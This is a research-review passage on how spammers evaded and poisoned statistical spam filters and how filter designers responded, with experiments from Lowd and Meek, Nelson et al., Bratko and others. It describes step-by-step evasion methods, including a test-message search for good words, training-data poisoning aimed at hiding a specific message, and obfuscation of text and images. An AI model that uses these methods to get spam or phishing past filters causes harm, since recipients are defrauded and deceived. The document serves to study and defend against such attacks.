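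Some users fared worse. In May 2004, one told the SpamBayes list that because of added stories and word lists, the program now rated more than half of his spam no higher than "suspect". Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, replied that he got lots of spam without this problem, and asked whether the user's training mail contained mistakes. Mark Hammond had suggested in Meyer's thread that such impressions can mislead because people notice the message whose random words happen to match their own mail, but never see the 500 similar messages that the filter caught.

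VHA, an alliance of American hospitals, installed Bogofilter for more than 2,000 accounts in April 2003. Blosser and Josephsen (2004) estimated in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that it had blocked 98% to 99% of spam for over a year, even though word salad and similar attacks "abound". One administrator spent four hours a week keeping it up to date, usually by training it on 15 to 20 reported messages a day.

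Graham's argument implies that the filter should have done worse than this, because all the accounts shared one word list, which gave spammers a single target. VHA's servers also rejected spam openly, so senders could see which messages had failed. But the estimate is based partly on users' complaints, and spammers may not have bothered to tailor an attack to 2,000 accounts.

Spammers did put more work into each message. According to conference notes on Apache's SpamAssassin wiki, Microsoft found an average of 1.33 evasion tricks per spam message in a 2003 sample from Hotmail and 1.73 a year later. One trick was to add links to respectable websites, which is a good-word attack with links instead of words. It appeared in none of the 2003 sample and 10% of the 2004 sample.

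### Learning from the messages that get through

Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free Bayesian filter. In 2004 he presented two attacks on it, which he describes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through.

The other attack used feedback. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) describes how he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. The messages contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when a mail program loads it. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second, "evil" filter on the words in it. This eventually gave him a small set of words that could get the spam past POPFile.

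The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to the Python mailing list's *spam classification breaker* thread guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. The words made no difference to the contributor's own filter. The attack worked, but it took 10,000 messages to get into one inbox, which is impractical for a spammer who needs millions of readers. Mail programs can also stop it by not loading remote images.

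Spammers had easier ways to learn someone's vocabulary. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) quoted Montanaro's suggestion that the programs that harvest addresses from web pages could also collect a few unusual words from the same page. The contributor who explained "Marriott" had seen a simpler version, though very rarely, in which the spammer replies to the target's post on a public mailing list and keeps the original text, which is full of the target's own words. This needs no test messages, but it takes more work than sending one text to everybody, and it only works on people who post in public.

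### Words that work on many people

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu looked for words that would work without feedback. They took a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software and added between 10 and 400 words, either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. They made 1,000 versions at each length and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, the second of which uses sequences of words as well as single words.

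CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 of the 1,000 versions still passed as ham.

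The test probably made SpamBayes look weaker than it was. The messages had almost no headers, and Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. According to the Apache notes, one of the researchers said most headers were left out because the spam and the ham came from different collections, so the headers would have revealed which messages were spam. The advertisement was also so short that the added words had few suspicious words to outweigh.

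In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek ran a larger test that did include header information. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, which they call maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

An attacker who cannot send test messages has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, as Peters had found. The most common English words helped, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the list. Choosing words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked far better, and anyone can collect spam for the comparison. With word counts from 1987 Reuters news articles, 112 words were enough against naive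 Bayes. With counts from 1992 newsgroup messages, 149 were enough against logistic regression.

An attacker with an account behind the filter can find better words:

1. Take one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. Change the accepted message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the filter's verdict flips. The message is now only just spam.
2. Add a dictionary word to this message and send it. If it gets through, the word is good. Repeat with other words.
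3. To find the strongest words, add a suspicious word as well and see which good words can still outweigh it.

The first two steps give a usable list, and the third shortens it but requires many more tests. The table shows how many words the attacker then has to add, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
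| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A large provider that uses one filter for everybody is therefore the most attractive target. Lowd and Meek did not test personal filters, so their results do not refute Graham's argument for using them. However, his claim that spammers cannot find good words does not hold for a shared filter.

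Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to attack. On ordinary mail, it missed 31% less spam. But it gave one word 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, while no word in the naive Bayes filter had more than about 13%. When Lowd and Meek retrained logistic regression to keep its weights smaller, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A developer who compares filters only on old mail could easily pick the more vulnerable one.

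Both filters were allowed to block 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that figure reflects volunteers' labelling mistakes. No real service could accept that rate, but Lowd and Meek found the filters even more vulnerable under a stricter limit of 5%.

### One word, a thousand times

POPFile was vulnerable to repetition because it counted every occurrence of a word in a message as separate evidence, whereas SpamBayes ignores repeats. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes adding the word "one" 1,000 times to a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had given a spam score of .9998. In the user's mail, "one" was nearly neutral, with probabilities of .536 for ham and .464 for spam. Each occurrence therefore multiplied the odds of ham by only 1.15, but a thousand occurrences multiplied them by about 10^62. About 61 repetitions would have been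 enough to make ham and spam equally likely.

The attack needs no knowledge of the user. Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that, in the word counts of several long-time POPFile users, 50% to 80% of the 100 most common English words leaned towards ham. They concluded that a spammer who picked one of those 100 words at random would get through 50% to 80% of the time, but they did not measure this by sending spam to those users. Bowers was right that some words are evidence of ham for most people, even in personal filters. The evidence is usually weak, so these words are dangerous mainly to a filter that counts every repetition.

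Correcting the mistake made the filter worse. If the user reclassified the message as spam, POPFile added 1,000 to the spam count for "one". After Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end" and reclassified them as spam, POPFile treated a short, friendly reply from a colleague as spam because it contained those words.

The remedies were simple: ignore more common words, limit how often one word can count, or disregard words with scores close to .5. But a programmer had to build them in, because retraining could not change how POPFile counted words. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained more generally that machine learning had "degenerated" into a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors, which Bayesian filters were supposed to have ended. He wanted filters to learn how to split up a message as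 well as how to score its parts.

### Retraining against good words

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could copy paragraphs that contain many good words, or use a language model to turn the list into sentences. A filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose to confuse an attacker's tests, but the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

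To test retraining as a defense, the researchers added good words one at a time to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, until each spam message got past the filter or had 100 extra words. They retrained the filters on this modified set, giving it extra weight, and then attacked them with a different 5,000 messages. Before retraining, adding the strongest words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for logistic regression. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked slightly more spam than it had before any attack, and logistic regression blocked only 0.15% less.

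The filter recovered well, but both sets of messages drew on the same list of 1,000 words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that retraining worked, but warned that it does so only if the next attack uses words the filter has already seen. A spammer with a new list regains the advantage. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

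### Judging a message in segments

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that would resist good words it had never seen in spam. They split each message into segments and treated the whole message as spam if any segment was spam. If p1, p2 and so on are the spam probabilities of the segments, then

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

Suppose one segment of a message scores .95 and another scores .01 (these numbers are invented). The formula gives 1 − .05 × .99, or about .95. If the spammer adds enough good words to lower the second score to .0001, the result is still about .95. In an ordinary filter, those words would have offset the sales pitch.

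Splitting a message into segments works only if the added good words end up in a different segment from the pitch. The simplest method cut each message in half, assuming that spammers add their words at the beginning or the end. A better one sorted the words into three segments, for words typical of spam, words typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words. Added good words then went into the same segment as the other innocent words, wherever the spammer had put them.

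The researchers sorted 36,674 messages from a TREC collection by date and divided them into eleven sets. They trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set the thresholds so that 90% of the messages each filter blocked were spam. The table gives the share of all spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
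|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Segments by halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam carried good words, so a result of 50% suggests that nearly all of the altered messages got past naive Bayes. They did so even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

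Jorgensen and colleagues tested a logistic regression filter that ignored innocent words altogether. The attack had no effect on it, but the filter never caught more than 72.3% of the spam, because it had discarded the evidence that separates a suspicious legitimate message from a real sales pitch. Sorting words into segments kept most of that evidence, though it lowered the catch rate on unaltered spam by about two percentage points.

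Spammers could also adapt to the segments. When the researchers put three good words before and after every six words of the original text, the filter that cut messages in half caught only 50.6% of the spam. Word position didn't affect the filter that sorted words by type, but that filter failed against an attacker who knew its training mail and features and added every useful good word to every spam message. It caught 74.3% of the spam, and more than a fifth of what it blocked was legitimate. Ordinary logistic regression caught 5.7% under the same attack. This is a worst case, because no spammer is likely to know that much about a filter.

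### Poisoning what the filter learns

A good-word attack is meant to get one message past the current filter, whereas poisoning is meant to change the filter the next time someone retrains it. The computer scientist Ed Felten described the problem on the blog Freedom to Tinker in June 2004, writing that Bayesian filters are "trained by the bad guys". A spammer who put "Fahrenheit" into millions of messages just before the release of Michael Moore's film of that name might have made filters block legitimate mail about it. Felten thought this would work best on words that were about to become common, since a user's filter would have little earlier evidence that they appear in legitimate mail.

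In an early test described in Graham-Cumming's 2006 article, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one run and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), took this much further against SpamBayes. They assumed that the victim would train the filter on the attacker's mail but would correctly label all of it as spam. The attack messages contained nearly every word a legitimate email might use. One version used a dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words from newsgroups, which include slang and misspellings.

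Robinson's formula shows why correct labels do not help. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. With Robinson's suggested starting values, the word scores about .05. If the user then marks as spam 101 attack messages that all contain the word, its score rises to about .90. A word that occurs in 100 legitimate messages rises from .005 to only .50. The attack therefore does the most damage to fairly rare words, such as the names and technical terms that Graham expected to protect legitimate mail.

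In the newsgroup version, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones (about 1%) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would get no benefit from a filter with that error rate. But the attack messages were much longer than ordinary ones. At 2%, they held more than six times as many tokens as all the other mail. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens that a filter learns from any one message.

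A more precise attack hides one message. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff names. The researchers tested this on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. The attack mail made up far more than 1% of the training mail, but the messages can be short, and the victim's other mail may seem normal.

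The researchers tried two defences. In the first, the program tests each new message before learning from it. It trains one small filter with the message and one without it, and compares how well they sort 50 others. Training on a dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. Rejecting messages that exceeded a limit between those figures stopped every dictionary attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The test could not detect the attack on a single bid, because that attack does its damage only when the bid arrives.

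The other defence reset the thresholds for spam and legitimate mail after each round of training, on the theory that poisoning raises all messages' scores together. Legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### Did spammers poison filters in practice?

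By 2006 companies disagreed about whether poisoning was a real threat, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched the kind of filter they sold. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said poisoning had little if any effect, while Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, said it worked.

Graham-Cumming tried a new attack of his own, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the spam probabilities of all the real words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, or more than 3,000 for each. The attack worked only because the filter retrained itself on everything it received. He concluded that poisoning was real, but "either impractical or defeatable". Because his evidence came from experiments, it doesn't show whether spammers were using such attacks.

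Mason helped publish one of the first poisoning attacks in 2004, and wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use it since. Their incentives may explain this. A spammer who ruins a stranger's filter earns nothing unless the stranger switches it off, and then every other spammer benefits too. The rival contractor has a better reason to attack, but such attacks would hardly show up in spam statistics. Researchers did find poisoning at a large webmail provider, where spammers used hijacked accounts to cast false votes.

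Some users worried that training on word salad would make their filters block good mail, but one contributor to the openSUSE mailing list (2004) had trained SpamAssassin on it and still had no false positives. Ordinary spam can cause such errors without any deliberate attack. VHA reported that its filter's own errors had blocked only two business messages. One was a staff survey, with some copies in English and others in both English and Spanish. Bogofilter blocked the copies with Spanish text because those words had appeared mostly in spam.

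### The race between retraining and new words

Retraining was the only defence that restored both of Lowd and Meek's filters, but it was also how the attack messages in Nelson's experiments did their damage. A provider cannot stop retraining, because a spammer's good words would then work for as long as the filter stayed in use. But the provider can be more careful about which messages the filter learns from and how much it learns from each.

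The speed of retraining also matters. One bot in the study of captured botnets sent at least 118 messages a minute, so it could have sent the 3,083 tests against naive Bayes in under half an hour. VHA's mail servers fetched new word lists only once a day. On those figures, a determined spammer should have beaten the filter easily, even though spammers cannot always tell which messages were blocked. VHA still stopped nearly all its spam, but that is only weak evidence that the filter could have withstood such attacks, since it suggests that few spammers were trying.

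Better evidence would have to come from a large provider that labels a random sample of its mail, as Hotmail did. The provider could compare copies of the same spam campaign with and without added words, and record how many of each reached the inbox in the hours before and after every retraining. If the added words helped spam get through for only an hour or two, text learning would have worked well against them. The provider could also test for poisoning by checking whether retraining on word salad made the filter block more of the legitimate mail that used the same words.

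## Can a filter read disguised text and pictures?

When spammers add words to a message, a filter can still find the sales pitch. They can also disguise the pitch itself, because a person sees letters on a screen while the filter receives the code that produces them. If spammers could always find code that displayed properly but that a program couldn't interpret, filters would eventually have to look at messages as people do, which is roughly what Stross expected. Filters could remain narrow AI if engineers could defeat each disguise with a small fix.

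### Disguised words

The simplest disguise is a changed spelling. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "100% Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee!" Spammers can also use look-alike characters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are identical on most screens, but a computer stores them as different characters. Spammers can even insert invisible characters in the middle of a word without changing how it looks.

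Spammers can also hide words using HTML, the code that formats most email. If a spammer writes "fr", then an HTML comment, which the mail program does not display, then "ee", the reader sees "free" but the filter may find two harmless fragments. Made-up tags work too, because mail programs ignore tags they don't recognise. A spammer can also replace a letter with its code number, such as 101 for "e". Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, showed a message made from text fragments in table cells, which lined up into words on the screen.

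A filter could undo all of these HTML tricks by laying out the message as a mail program does and reading the result. But Heckerman, one of the researchers behind Microsoft's 1998 filter, wrote with colleagues that this took too much computing power for a busy mail server, so filters needed fixes that used less.

The share of spam sent to Hotmail that replaced letters with code numbers fell from 5% in 2003 to 0% in 2004. Legitimate mail almost never does this to an ordinary letter, so Microsoft could detect the trick without working out what the word was. Over the same period, the share that split words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers can split a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and a filter can't penalise every tag inside a word because putting half a word in bold also creates one.

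Graham-Cumming predicted in 2003 that spam would become simpler and rely less on tricks. A year later he thought this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected. But in Hotmail's sample, the average number of tricks per message rose that year, and according to notes on Apache's wiki, up to 20% of spam in 2004 used word disguises. Spammers dropped the tricks that filters caught and used the others more.

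### When the disguise gives the spam away

Detecting code numbers worked because honest writers have no reason to hide an ordinary letter. Fawcett reports that some filters removed stray punctuation and made-up tags before scanning a message, and counted the disguise as extra evidence of spam. Graham's filter had learned to treat "V1agra" in much the same way.

These repairs work only on disguises that an engineer has anticipated or that the filter has already encountered. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) describes a filter that does not divide messages into words.

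A compression program makes a file smaller by giving short codes to the characters it expects and long codes to the ones it doesn't. Ideally, a character with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. A compression-based filter trains one model on spam and another on ham, and then calculates which of them would compress a new message into fewer bits. Each model predicts a character from the few that come before it:

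P(message) ≈ the product, over every character, of P(character, given the k characters before it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message contains "vi@gra" and the filter has reached the last letter. The spam model's training text included "vi@gr", and the model gives "a" a probability of .9, which takes about 0.15 bits to encode. The ham model's training text did not include it, and that model gives "a" a probability of .01, which takes about 6.6 bits. That letter alone multiplies the odds of spam over ham by 90.

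Bratko's filter set k to 6. A full table for that length would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ probabilities, far more than any collection of mail could supply, so the filter used prediction by partial matching. This method stores only the strings that occur in its training mail and falls back on shorter ones when necessary. If a string has occurred four times, followed by "a" three times and by "@" once, the method subtracts half an occurrence from each count, giving "a" a probability of 2.5 / 4, or .625, and "@" a probability of .5 / 4, or .125. The remaining .25 goes to all other characters, according to what usually follows the last five characters, then the last four, and so on.

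A new spelling therefore does not defeat the filter. Even if "v1agr@" is new to the filter, the fragments "v1a" and "gr@" have probably appeared in other spellings, and they are rare in legitimate mail. A token filter would treat the whole string as an unknown word.

Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, compared two compression filters with six established filters on a public TREC collection. With one false positive allowed per 1,000 legitimate messages, the compression filters missed between 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam, and the established filters missed between 2.6% and 6.9%. The results were closer across all four collections in the 2005 TREC competition, where Bratko's entry missed 3.78% at the same threshold and CRM114 missed 3.46%. With one false positive allowed per 10,000, Bratko's entry missed 19.81%, and the next best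 of the leading filters missed 25.84%.

Bratko and colleagues also let the models keep learning as they worked through a message, so that a repeated pattern counted for less each time. They gave the example of a legitimate email about drug discovery that used "medicine" and "drugs" repeatedly. An ordinary filter might count every occurrence and block the message, much as POPFile counted the word "one" a thousand times. In two of six tests, the change more than halved the chance that a legitimate message would score as more spam-like than a spam message, and in three others it reduced that chance substantially.

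Compression filters work without identifying what words mean or even where they begin and end. Heckerman and colleagues admitted that nobody fully understood why these filters worked so well on spam. They thought the method was promising for personal filters but saw two problems for a large provider. The models were large (one of Bratko's test filters used up to 2 gigabytes of memory), and they could contain pieces of people's real email, which a company could not safely distribute.

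A spammer could choose substitutions that also occur in legitimate mail, so Bratko's claim that any form of disguise would only make spam easier to recognise is too strong. In *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, Burago (2014) proposed three statistical methods for choosing character changes that would reverse a compression-based filter's classification.

### Words in pictures

All these filters needed text, and image spam moved the sales pitch into a picture. *Image Spam* (Schneier, 2007) quotes an article that summed up the idea as "Computers can't see."

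Image spam could beat two kinds of filter at once. Learning filters looked for suspicious words, and matching filters compared new mail with known spam, such as messages sent to spamtraps. Together they made life hard for a spammer, who might find one text that the learning filter accepted but could not send it to millions of people without the matching filter recognising it. Random, harmless text around a picture got past both. Heckerman and colleagues describe what followed:

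1. Spammers stored the pictures on websites and put links to them in their messages. This saved bandwidth, because most people never opened the message and so never loaded the picture. Many providers responded by blocking most pictures from the web.
2. Spammers put the pictures inside the messages. At first they sent the same picture millions of times, so filter makers began to match new pictures against known ones.
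3. Spammers changed each copy at random. Some also cut the picture into pieces, which the mail program put back together on the screen.

The simplest kind of matching computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the image file. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, although no reader would notice the difference. Filter designers therefore turned next to reading the words in the picture.

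### Why reading the picture was not enough

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into ordinary text. Heckerman and colleagues thought it too slow for mail servers and probably too inaccurate against spammers trying to defeat it.

Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, thought the computing demands of OCR were manageable. A filter could run OCR only on messages it could not classify with less demanding tests, and store the extracted text so that it never had to process an identical picture twice. They tested the idea with commercial OCR software and a support vector machine trained on ordinary email text. With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false positives, the filter missed 36.9% of the image spam from the researchers' own mailboxes when it used only the ordinary text, 25.3% when it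 also used the words from the pictures, and 19.0% when it used those words alone.

The OCR software's mistakes hardly mattered. When the researchers extracted the words by hand, the filter that used both kinds of text missed 24.6%, almost the same share. In a few cases the mistakes helped, because the software garbled financial terms that were common in the legitimate mail, which came from Enron. But none of that legitimate mail contained pictures, so the test could not show how often the filter would block legitimate mail that did. The spammers had also not yet begun to obscure the words in their pictures, though Fumera and colleagues expected them to start.

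Spammers soon began obscuring the text in their pictures. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out the irony that these pictures looked like the CAPTCHAs that websites use against spammers' own programs. In 2007 Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well this worked. They replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam messages with their own, obscured in three ways and to varying degrees. People could still read all of them. SpamAssassin's OCR add-on added 3 points to a message's score if it found a suspicious word in a picture.

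The add-on recognised every clear picture. At the highest level of disguise, it recognised about 66% of the pictures with uneven letters over coloured shapes, but none of those with randomly coloured text and backgrounds or with thin lines cut through the letters. Even when the add-on failed, SpamAssassin as a whole caught 75% to 90% of the messages, as long as its learned word filter and online checks were both on.

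The result was similar with the original pictures. SpamAssassin caught over 80% of the image spam without reading the pictures, and OCR raised the catch by only 6 percentage points. The online checks, which included blocklists and shared databases of known spam, contributed much more than the word filter. This supports the view that reputation matters more than wording, although the spam may have been old enough for the databases to have already listed it. The researchers measured only missed spam, so the experiment does not show how much legitimate mail the same settings would have blocked.

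Biggio and colleagues thought OCR would remain useful against phishing. A message that claims to come from a bank has to look professional, so the phisher can't cover it with coloured noise.

### Detecting the noise

Another fix was to look for signs of tampering. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed converting a picture to black and white and measuring whether its letters were broken, stuck together or surrounded by specks. These faults make OCR fail, so a spammer who obscured the words more thoroughly would also give the detector more evidence. Hotmail used the same principle to detect encoded letters.

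Other classifiers used colour, texture and shape, which can be measured without reading any text in the picture, and one SpamAssassin add-on also checked the picture's proportions and file size. An advertisement made of text tends to have large areas of flat colour and many sharp edges, while a holiday photograph has smooth changes of colour. The classifiers learn from labelled pictures which combinations of features are typical of spam.

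In tests published around 2008, one classifier of this type was right about 98% of the time. Another caught 90% of spam images and wrongly flagged 0.86% of legitimate ones. That false positive rate is more than 2,000 times the limit Microsoft now sets for all legitimate mail, so the classifier could have contributed to a message's score but could not safely have blocked mail by itself. It would also have had trouble with legitimate pictures that were mostly text, such as party invitations.

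### Why image spam declined

Image spam grew quickly. Pictures appeared in 4% of the spam that Fumera and colleagues received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% of what they received between April and August 2006. According to Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), image spam peaked at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007. It then fell to 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June.

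Security companies credited better filters for the decline in image spam. In The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files* (2007), Matt Sergeant of the security company MessageLabs adds that some large businesses had blocked all email with image attachments. Such a block makes no attempt to understand the message, and it must have stopped some legitimate mail. Computerworld's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam* quotes a consultant who also credited blocklists.

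These explanations come mostly from companies that sold filters. A change in what spammers were advertising may also have mattered. Image spam took off as a way to push up the price of cheap shares. Stock tips suited it well because the reader can buy the shares through any broker, so the email needs no link and the filter has no domain to look up. Prince (2007), in *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, reports that the security company Marshal saw stock spam fall from 50% of all spam in February to 5% in June, although other companies disagreed.

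Symantec found that spam still made up about 65% of email in June 2007, while the senders of stock tips were moving to PDF files. Businesses needed PDFs for work, so they could not block them as readily as pictures. One PDF newsletter promoting a German company's shares went out more than 5 billion times in its first few days, according to the security company IronPort. In July, MessageLabs estimated that PDFs made up about 30% of spam, while McAfee estimated 2.6%.

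Spammers and filters then repeated the earlier contest in a few weeks. Liston (2007), in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)*, noticed that spammers first put plain text in the PDFs and then switched to pictures of text, presumably because filters could extract the plain text. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) lists spam sent as spreadsheets, password-protected files and an audio recording that promoted a stock. By the end of August, PDFs had fallen from a peak of nearly 20% of spam to less than 1%, according to Symantec's estimates in eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

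Part of the reason may be that each new format took more effort to read. Most mail programs displayed a picture automatically, but people had to open a PDF, and many had learned not to open attachments from strangers. The disguise got the message into the inbox, but fewer people read it.

### One repair for many spellings

Fawcett predicted that developers would work less on new ways to combine a filter's features and more on programs that could find new features as spammers changed their disguises. RETVec, a text encoder that Google described in 2023 after a year of testing, comes close to being such a program. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. Older encoders often gave a misspelled word very different numbers from the original, or treated it as unknown.

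RETVec works from individual characters and accepts any character in any language. A small neural network with about 200,000 adjustable values turns them into the final list of numbers. Google trained this network on deliberately altered words using metric learning, a method that teaches it to give similar numbers to versions of the same word. Even a misspelling nobody has used before should therefore get numbers close to those of the correct spelling. The classifier that receives the numbers is a Transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models.

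Gmail's spam classifier detected 38% more spam and produced 19.4% fewer false positives after RETVec replaced its previous encoder. The classifier also needed 83% less time on Google's specialised AI chips.

Google did not publish the detection rates behind these percentages. The old version must have caught at most about 72% of the spam in the test, because a 38% increase from any higher rate would put the new rate above 100%. Gmail's complete filter catches far more than 72%, so the comparison probably covers either the text classifier alone or only the harder spam that other checks had let through.

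Like a human reader, RETVec can recognise a word despite its spelling, but it does not work out what the sender wants. It gives "V1agra" and "Viagra" nearly the same numbers, which may hide the disguise and put it at a disadvantage compared with a compression filter. A provider can avoid this by checking for odd characters separately.

### Links in pictures

A QR code is a pattern of squares that usually contains a web address. Phishers put these codes in emails so that the text contains no link for a filter to check. The recipient scans the code with a phone, which may not have the security software that protects a work computer.

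The phisher can't obscure the code as freely as the words in image spam, because an ordinary phone has to be able to read it. A filter can run the same decoding program and check the address like any other link, without understanding the message. Phishers can hinder this by cutting the code into two pictures that appear side by side, since a filter that examines each file separately won't find a complete code in either. The filter then has to lay out the message as it will appear on the screen, which took too much computing power for mail servers when spammers were splitting words. Even if the filter decodes the address, it may lead to a new domain or a respected website, as in the earlier contest over links.

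## How quickly does a filter go out of date?

If filters kept working because they were retrained, a filter should get worse when nobody updates it, and the same simple learner should recover when retrained on fresh mail. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on stored mail, and the results depend heavily on whose mail they used.

### Why mail changes

Drift is change over time in what spam and ham look like, which makes a fixed filter less accurate. In 2003 Fawcett complained that most researchers ignored drift and tested filters by counting their errors on one fixed collection of messages. He called the real task "in vivo" filtering, after the term for experiments on living organisms, because a live filter receives mail that keeps changing, partly in response to the filter.

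Some of the change comes from new products and scams. Fawcett counted words week by week in one archive of spam from 2002. "Free" and "click" came and went throughout the year, but "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" suddenly became common in week 18, when a scam about Nigerian bank accounts spread. In April 2003 spammers advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon ended, and by the time Fawcett wrote, few of the words peculiar to it still helped identify spam.

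Ordinary mail changes too. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, note that legitimate messages in the Enron collection rose from 2,630 in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, as the company was collapsing. The proportion of spam can change even faster. For one user in Fawcett's article, it ranged from 32% to 90% of daily mail within a month. The odds that a message was spam therefore ranged from about 0.47:1 to 9:1, so the same words should have led to odds 19 times higher on the worst day than on the best, an adjustment Graham's formula could not make.

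The remaining cause is deliberate evasion. A scam can go out of fashion even if no one filters it, but spammers evade in response to the filter, so a better filter gives them more reason to change.

### Tests that keep the mail in order

Researchers often test a filter by shuffling a collection of messages, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The filter may then learn from messages sent after the ones it has to judge, including other copies of the same spam. *Time-Sensitive Sampling for Spam Filtering* (2004) showed that this makes a filter look more accurate than it will be on future mail. The mistake has persisted, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists data-splitting errors among the most common defects in published work on detecting attacks.

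The TREC spam track, which ran from 2005 to 2007, gave filters messages one at a time, in the order they had arrived. For each message, the filter returned a verdict and a spam score, then received the correct answer and could learn from it before the next message. In 2005 the organisers tested 53 filters this way. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, used the same approach on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. They found that content-based filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

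Real users don't correct a filter after every message. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a second test in which filters received the correct labels late, after an average of 500 to 1,000 further messages, or several days' mail. All but a few filters did worse. Drift would cause this, but the delay also left each filter with fewer labelled messages at any moment, which matters most when a filter has just started learning.

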